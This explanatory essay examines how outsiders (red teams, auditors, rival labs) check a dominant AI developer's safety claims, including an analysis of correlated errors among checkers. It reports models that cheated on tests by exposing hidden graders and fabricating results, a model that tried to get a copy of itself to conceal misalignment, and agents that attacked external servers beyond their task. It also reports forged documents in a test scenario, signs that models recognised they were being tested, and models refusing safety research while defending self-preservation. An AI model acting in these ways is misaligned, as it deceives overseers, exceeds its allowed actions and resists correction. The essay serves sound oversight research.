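# Outside Scrutiny of a Dominant AI Developer: Red Teams, Audits, Research Access and Tests by Rivals

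## What would outside scrutiny of a dominant AI developer have to replace?

Outside scrutiny of an AI developer means that people who do not work for it check its models and its statements about their safety. The most relevant companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI applies the term to any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations (the elementary calculations that make up training) and places OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a handful of others above it.

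AI developers compete, so each has some reason to examine the others' work closely. A dominant developer would be one so far ahead that no rival could match its models or expertise. None exists in December 2026. If one emerged, who would check that its models were as safe as it said, and could outsiders invited by the company do this?

### What developers claim

An AI model is usually called aligned if it behaves as its developer intends and does not pursue harmful aims of its own. An alignment claim is a developer's statement that its model is aligned, and such claims vary considerably in strength. Some only compare a model with its predecessors. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.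 OpenAI had made a stronger claim in September, partly about other developers' models, when its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned".

Other claims concern an absolute level of risk. Developers make these claims in risk reports, which present evidence and argue that the risk from their models is at a stated level. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked whether the model posed a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to much greater harm later. It called the model its best-aligned release to date but conceded that the model sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles. Claims about absolute risk are the hardest to support because they cover situations that nobody has tested.

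A dominant developer could not usefully compare its models with a rival's, because no rival would have a comparable model. It could still compare each model with the one before, but that comparison could show steady improvement even if every model in the series had the same fault.

### Why outsiders struggle to check the claims

The company holds most of the evidence. An ordinary customer has black-box access, which means seeing what goes into a model and what comes out. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its internal activity or its training data, and developers rarely grant it to outsiders. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the leading companies' system cards, the technical reports that developers publish alongside their models. It found that outsiders could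 not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, which relied on internal testing tools, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Even invited testers can lack access to evidence. When Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra, it could not see the written reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had to use the older GPT-5.5 for part of its comparison.

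Full access would not be enough, because the tests are immature. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to the AI news site Transformer. To test models for the same temptation, OpenAI then took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must capture a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding test equipment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that at maximum effort GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

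Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, took such sudden drops to near zero as a sign that OpenAI was suppressing particular misbehaviours and leaving the drives behind them in place, according to remarks quoted by Transformer. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to target this test, which counts somewhat against his reading. But the UK government's AI Security Institute designed its own version of the test and got a worse result. In 60 of 499 simulated runs, Astra went outside its assignment to attack targets on the internet, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. The institute could not establish how much Astra's behaviour depended on a suspicion that it was in a simulation.

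Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo had three days to test Astra and found that, at maximum effort, the model voiced this awareness in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The system card for the next version, which the blogger thezvi reviewed in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of evaluation awareness than before.

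Outside scrutiny would also have to replace the developer's grading of its own models. One of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence for Astra is a simulation built on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor drew 73. OpenAI also built the simulator, defined what counted as serious, ran the monitor that raised the flags and wrote up the result. To its credit, it spelled out the limits of its alignment tests, and added in a later revision that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Still, a company that both designs a test and reports the result has a lot of room to choose what to stress. The Simula researchers made this complaint about Anthropic, which reported outside testers' finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research, but placed it beneath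 a reassuring headline.

California's law mostly leaves this arrangement in place. A large frontier developer must write, implement and publish its own safety framework (CalMatters bill digest), which must explain how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Initial proposals would have required third-party audits, but the final act does not (Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*).

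### If one company led alone

Suppose a company's alignment method contains a mistake, such as teaching models to look good to a grader while doing little for their conduct when no grader is around. With several developers at the frontier, the mistake affects that company's models, but other developers, using different methods, may avoid it and even notice it. If one dominant developer makes every frontier system, the mistake affects them all. It can also affect the models used for checking. OpenAI used one of its earlier models to search Astra's reasoning for signs that it was trying to look good to its overseers, and another to judge how realistic the coding simulation was. If those models had shared a fault with Astra, they might well have missed it.

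Even a sincere company can overlook its own errors for a long time, particularly when nobody with equal means is looking for them. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted one such case from that report, in which a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters against dangerous requests, lasted eleven months before the company noticed. Such a safeguard is presumably simpler to inspect than a model's aims, and Anthropic has had to revise its view of those aims as well. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

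Competition pushes AI companies to release early, as their own leaders admit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed in September 2026 that the race should slow. A dominant developer without rivals would have more time for safety work, but there would be no other developer of its size to point out errors in that work.

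### The market in December 2026

For now this is a hypothetical case. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that combines several benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index, had Anthropic nearly five points ahead of every other company on 9 June 2026. By September Anthropic and OpenAI stood level at the top of the index that Artificial Analysis publishes, with 53 points each. Google moved into first place on 28 October with 59, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* records, and within two weeks Anthropic had taken the lead back with Claude Fable 5.2, on 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. (The firm revised the index several times over these months, so the scores do not form a single series.)

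Anthropic's lead is far from dominance, because a rival can close a lead like this over one summer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in second place on 17 November, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tie at 62 one setting lower, and the research group Epoch AI has Astra level with Fable on its own index.

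All the evidence about outside checks comes from developers whose customers can still switch to a rival, so it may overstate how well those checks would work on a dominant developer. Some investors want this competition to continue. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the biggest worry would be total dominance by one company, partly because government bodies will need to compare prices and regulatory compliance, according to *Το ατελείωτο «Game of Thrones» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, published in the spring by the Greek outlet Newsbeast.

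### What a rival supplies

A rival checks the leader partly on purpose and partly just by existing. It serves six functions, which are separated here because a substitute may perform only some of them.

1. Different methods. A rival builds and tests models in its own way, which guards against correlated error, the tendency of two checkers to miss the same flaw because they share methods, data or assumptions. Google and Anthropic, for example, have very different cultures and have taken dramatically different approaches to building models, as Lee (2025), in *Google and Anthropic approach LLMs differently*, describes.

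2. A motive to find faults. A rival gains when the leader's model looks bad: on launching GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published results that put it 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

3. Comparable skill and resources. Google's best model stood tenth on the Intelligence Index in early September, by the account in Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and the company had the staff and the computers to reach first place eight weeks later.

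4. Access to evidence. A rival knows from its own training runs what tends to go wrong, and it can sometimes examine the leader's models directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each ran its own safety tests on the other's.

5. Consequences for failure. Customers can leave: at Every, a 30-person company that tries out new models before release, nobody who tested GPT-6.2 Astra went back to using it, as thezvi reports.

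6. A fallback if the leader's approach fails. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off Fable 5 worldwide to comply with an emergency US export directive, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had been about five points behind it, was still there to use.

Two of these examples need a caution. Customers also punish things that a safety researcher would not consider failures. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* lists some users' objections to the guardrails on Fable 5 among the reasons for OpenAI's gains on Anthropic, so those customers were, if anything, penalising a precaution. As for the fallback, Anthropic's own older model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the test of work tasks that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that month. It was the better replacement for most customers, but would have been a poor one if the problem had been in Anthropic's alignment method, which the older model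 might share.

### Possible substitutes

A dominant developer could arrange outside checks in several ways. The most familiar is external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, usually before release and with the developer's agreement.

A dominant developer could also submit to third-party review and audit. In a third-party audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. A review of a risk report is narrower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked from unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such a reviewer can disagree with the developer. In its later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Reviewers and auditors can also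 serve as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised it. These checks depend heavily on somebody asking for them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the trust that helps to govern Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not use it.

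Independent researchers could get structured access, which is controlled use of a model or its internals without a copy of the model. The developer could fund researchers to pursue approaches to alignment that differ from its own and might show it to be mistaken. It could also invite cross-lab evaluation, in which another developer runs its own safety tests on the leader's models, although a dominant developer's rivals would by definition have weaker models and less expertise.

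## How good a check is a real rival?

Invited checkers need only be compared with real rivals, because no AI developer has ever faced an ideal one. Real rivals use similar methods and seldom inspect each other's models, and the pressure between them sometimes weakens safety work. The evidence for estimating what a dominant developer would lose without rivals consists of some dated episodes from the industry and a larger body of experiments, the oldest from the 1980s, on how often separate checkers miss the same thing.

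### What rivals have done for safety

Rivals appear to inspect each other's models directly only rarely. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, much of the critical outside evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, neither of which sells a competing model. The comparisons developers publish at launch tend to cover skill and price.

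Rivals have probably had more influence by example. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it means to assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that no company had published such a policy before. OpenAI followed with a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A developer without rivals could still write a policy like this, but outsiders would have no other company's version to compare it with.

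Rivals also give dissatisfied staff somewhere to go. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, publicly complained that safety had lost out to new products, and joined Anthropic the same month. An employee who resigned from a dominant developer could not continue the same work with comparable models elsewhere, so a threat to leave would probably worry managers less.

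Customers can also leave, but when they leave because of guardrails, as some did with Fable 5, the developer has a reason to loosen those guardrails.

### What competition costs

The best-documented drawback concerns that same Anthropic policy. On 24 February 2026 the company released version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the commitments the company abandoned included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

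A company has an interest in blaming its competitors for a broken promise, and competition was not the only reason given. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake from the start, according to thezvi. Still, a dominant developer could not have blamed competitors. GovAI hopes that other companies will copy the risk reports introduced in the new version, but worries that they will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

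Developers have found it hard to slow down alone. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers asked the US government in 2026 to help pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Some pauses are still possible despite competition. Fortune (2026) reported in September on temporary slowdowns, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

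Haste can also shorten testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. Apollo had three days with Astra, which is consistent with that report. Nobody knows how much longer a developer without rivals would allow for testing, since investors and customers set deadlines too.

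Secrecy makes rivals less useful as checkers, because they cannot examine methods they cannot see. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Secrecy also may not keep developers' methods different, because a developer can copy a rival's model without seeing how it works by training its own model on the rival's outputs, a technique called distillation.

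Distillation can work with very little data. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), researchers trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on just 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out tasks. On one measure of tool use, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to an unrelated model, DeepSeek R1, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On another measure it became more similar to both, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If a rival's model has picked up habits from the leader's model this way, it may also have picked up some of its faults, which the rival is then less likely to notice.

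### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose that two checkers each miss a certain flaw with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one checker's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss together. The probability that both miss is then

p² + r·p(1 − p)

To see why, we can count a miss as 1 and a find as 0. The product of the two checkers' scores is 1 only when both miss, so the probability of a double miss is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, here p², plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is r times the variance of each score, and that variance is p(1 − p).

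If each checker misses one flaw in five (p = 0.2), the results are as follows.

| Correlation between misses | Two checkers both miss | Five checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The figure of 5.9% needs an extra assumption, because the correlation between pairs does not settle how often a whole group fails. It comes from a beta-binomial model, in which flaws vary in difficulty: nearly every checker finds some of them and hardly any checker finds others. For a flaw of a given difficulty, the checkers succeed or fail independently. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the probability that all five miss is

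0.2 × 0.6 × 0.73 × 0.8 × 0.84 ≈ 0.059

Each factor is the chance that the next checker misses the flaw, given that all the earlier ones missed it. The first checker misses 20% of flaws. The fifth misses 84% of those that reach it, because a flaw that four checkers have missed is probably hard to find.

In this model, it takes nine similar checkers to do better than two independent ones. The independent checker can be less skilled than the others. If a checker who misses 20% of flaws is paired with an independent one who misses 29%, together they miss 5.8%, slightly less than the five similar checkers do. Adding one checker who works differently can therefore catch more flaws than adding several good ones who think alike.

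This calculation counts a flaw as exposed if even one checker finds it. That rule suits safety scrutiny better than a majority vote, as long as someone has time to follow up the false alarms, which also increase with the number of checkers.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers used a two-program version in the flap controls of the Airbus A310. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

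*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

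Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed, for example, that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Using two universities did not prevent shared faults, because every one found in the preliminary analysis turned up at both. Experience did not prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

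These programs were small, at most 1,004 lines long, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and the two researchers published a rebuttal, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and varied the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected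 if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, which many programs made, was to use the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Changing the supplier helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same coding system and 87 of 158 pairs from different ones. But none of the Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed, so anyone who compared one with a faulty program would have seen them disagree and could have found the mistake. Voting also helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three 419 times, apparently because voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program and left the shared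 ones.

An experiment like this can disprove that two versions fail independently, but it cannot establish that they do where failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli made this point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If each version almost never fails, no practical number of tests would reveal how often the two fail together. The most serious alignment failures are presumably that rare.

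### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI models from competing companies may resemble each other in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions, and pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

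Models were more alike when they came from the same developer and when they were more accurate. On Helm, pairs from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more. On the larger leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company.

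Almost anyone would choose some wrong answers, so high agreement on wrong answers is not conclusive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses other models to estimate how attractive each wrong answer is, and counts only agreement beyond what that attractiveness would predict.

Another weakness of simple comparisons is that two accurate models often agree merely because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this. Their measure takes the agreement observed between two models, subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce, and divides the difference by its largest possible value. The result is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 for perfect agreement. They sorted 130 models into five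 groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Their test of AI judges is more worrying for anyone who wants models to check models. Nine judges marked free-text answers without a key, and all favoured models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67% correct, though their real scores on the multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%. If a rival's model resembles the leader's, it may likewise accept the leader's errors as correct.

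These studies used models that are now old, but the pattern holds for newer ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a language test with 1,000 items, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. To express how much the models duplicated each other, he converted their average correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

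k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2, and at that correlation no number of further judges could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. (People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable.)

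Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges much closer to the current frontier: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each correctly picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, close to the factor of 7.4 that the formula for two checkers gives for an error rate of 8%. Because each model made only about 30 errors in 400 comparisons, the correlation is uncertain and lies somewhere between 0.42 and 0.68.

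The same experiment suggests that weaker models may also be useful as checkers. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely available ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 judges. In a majority vote, however, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone were right 93.3% of the time. Less accurate judges can make a vote less accurate, but they can still be valuable where one good objection is enough.

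How similar two companies' models are also depends on the task. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 real events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, which he contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 in that study, but only 0.12 across the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where several other models reached 0.90 with each other. Two leading companies can evidently produce models that fail differently, at least on some tasks.

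### Why competitors converge

All these experiments measure answers to test questions or faults in programs. Nobody has measured how often two AI companies overlook the same flaw in alignment, and a company's safety team can do much that a model answering questions cannot. The nearest evidence comes from a second data set that Hossain and colleagues used, on the safety of responses. The judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right only 71% of the time on this data set, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. By the formula, when one of them misjudges a pair of responses, another does too about 70% of the time. A rival with similar blind spots would catch some of the leader's mistakes, but fewer than half.

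Shared blind spots may arise because companies use similar alignment methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. In the most familiar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards those they prefer. A similar method replaces the people with another AI that applies written principles. In a third, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one.

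Dung and Mai argue that advances in capability could defeat all three methods, though in different ways. Human raters could not judge the work of a model far more skilled than they are, and a sudden jump in capability could leave a supervising AI too weak for the model it supervises. All three methods could also fail if a model learned early in training to feign good behaviour, if judging work proved no easier than doing it, or if a model behaved well in training but drew the wrong lesson for new situations. None of the methods prevents emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. Dung and Mai ran no experiments and call their result exploratory.

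Some methods avoid most of these problems but put the developer using them at a competitive disadvantage. One proposal, Scientist AI, would build systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals of their own. Such systems would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, and private companies are unlikely to accept that while a rival might overtake them. Competition therefore discourages the differences in method that would make rivals most useful as checks. A dominant developer could more easily accept the disadvantage, though it might see no reason to try such a method.

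The evidence that alignment training causes the shared errors is weak, however. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found shared failures that a common architecture or ancestry did not explain, and lists alignment strategies as one of several possible causes. When Hossain and colleagues trained small models with one common reinforcement-learning method, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Overlapping training data could matter just as much, and competitors who train their models on the same public internet cannot easily avoid it.

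Deliberate differences in method seem to reduce shared errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), researchers had AI models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, sometimes twice in one notation and sometimes once in each of two deliberately different notations. When both versions were wrong, they had the same error less often with two notations than with one (21.9% against 25.2% on one set of tasks, and 5.7% against 10.1% on another). Knight and Leveson had recommended something similar in 1986. They noted that hardware designers work out which failures two designs would share and change the designs to remove them, rather than trusting separate teams to produce different designs by chance.

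## What do external red teams find, and what do they miss?

A developer without rivals could still draw on other people's methods through external red-teaming. Outsiders have found serious faults this way, including some that developers' own tests missed. They would find it much harder to show that a model has no serious faults, which a strong alignment claim requires.

### How a pre-release test works

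OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside testing. In an independent evaluation, an organisation applies its own methods to a risk such as scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. In a methodology review, outsiders examine experiments the developer has already run. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it helps. OpenAI uses the term "red teaming" only for attacks on particular safeguards, but an evaluation for scheming is also red teaming in the wider sense, because the outsiders build situations designed to elicit misbehaviour.

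An independent evaluation starts with the tester signing a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers payment that never depends on the result, but some testers decline it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts free access and usage from AI companies but no fee.

The developer then lets the tester use the model through an API, an interface for programmers, while the model stays on the company's computers. The tester may first get a checkpoint, a snapshot from partway through development, and later the version the company plans to release. OpenAI sometimes supplies a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful, so that testers can see what the model could do at worst. It has also let several testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

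The developer keeps more control over publication than over any other part of external testing. Under the contract terms OpenAI has made public, an unreleased model's test outputs are the company's confidential information, and the tester needs written approval to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for secrets and leave the conclusions alone, and OpenAI apparently did so. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

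The developer also decides what to do with the findings. Outside reviewers persuaded OpenAI to change its experiments on gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, and the company gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. Live Science's *The more advanced AI models get, the better they are at deceiving* reports that in 2025 Apollo recommended that Anthropic not deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. In one of Apollo's scenarios, the model was instructed to promote animal welfare at a company that had decided to put profit first. It forged legal documents and signatures, and wrote a press release about an ethical policy the company had never adopted. Anthropic released a later version of the model. Apollo could only advise Anthropic, and OpenAI's published terms don't give its testers any more power than that.

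### How much the practice varies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared outside testing at eight developers in 2025. Much of its information came from the companies.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Longest access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | Not stated | After company review |
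| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine organisations | Two to three weeks | With approval; freely for separate tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Three to five weeks | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Over five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Not stated | Freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No testing mentioned | – | – |

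On paper, xAI had some of the best terms. It offered the longest access and a model without safeguards, and it reported that testing finished before its own staff used the model widely. But it did not name the testers, so all of this is hard to check. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gave xAI a D− for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, the highest grade in that category, and four of the nine companies failed. OpenAI came out ahead, partly because it works with a wide range of outside testers.

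In 2024, a common complaint was that developers gave outsiders hardly any access to models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. The complaint about access no longer applies to the leading companies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one with its guardrails off), the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

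A company can still exclude a tester. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, though it let similar American organisations test the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had never excluded the institute before, and had not explained why it did so when ITPro published. By November the institute was again among the testers, for Mythos 5.2.

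### Faults that outsiders found

METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual metric, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to expose the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

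The cheating made the measurement almost useless. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted every cheat as a failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheats as successes. When it excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

OpenAI disclosed in its own system card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, as R&D World noted. METR added a comparison with other public models and evidence that cheating could distort a headline measure of ability by a factor of more than 20.

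The evaluation concentrated on capability, but METR also drew a conclusion about alignment from internal incidents that OpenAI had told it about. In some of these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, since a company that catches and reports this much would probably notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

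GPT-6 Astra arrived less than three months later and showed such a drop, to zero, in OpenAI's test with planted targets. A real improvement would produce the same result. METR had already written that a traditional pre-release test could not settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

Astra did go outside its assignment in the UK institute's version of that test. This remains the clearest case of outsiders finding what a developer had missed.

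### Tests that found no sabotage, or never looked

An earlier study by the institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested for a more dangerous fault, whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The study covered a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.

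Each scenario combined four choices: the purpose of the research (such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself), the method, whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the tested model worked alone or with a user. Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation, playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's commands. If the tested model refused or became suspicious, Sonnet could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

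An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged all of them false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did, however, often refuse to help with safety research, sometimes arguing that a model's self-preservation was valid and worth protecting. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also declined to format some text for the study itself because the research involved deception. A developer that plans to hand safety research to its models needs to know about these refusals, even if an open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage.

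The study was not fully independent of Anthropic. Souly and colleagues built their test on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, and used an Anthropic model to run it, so the test may miss some of the same problems the company misses.

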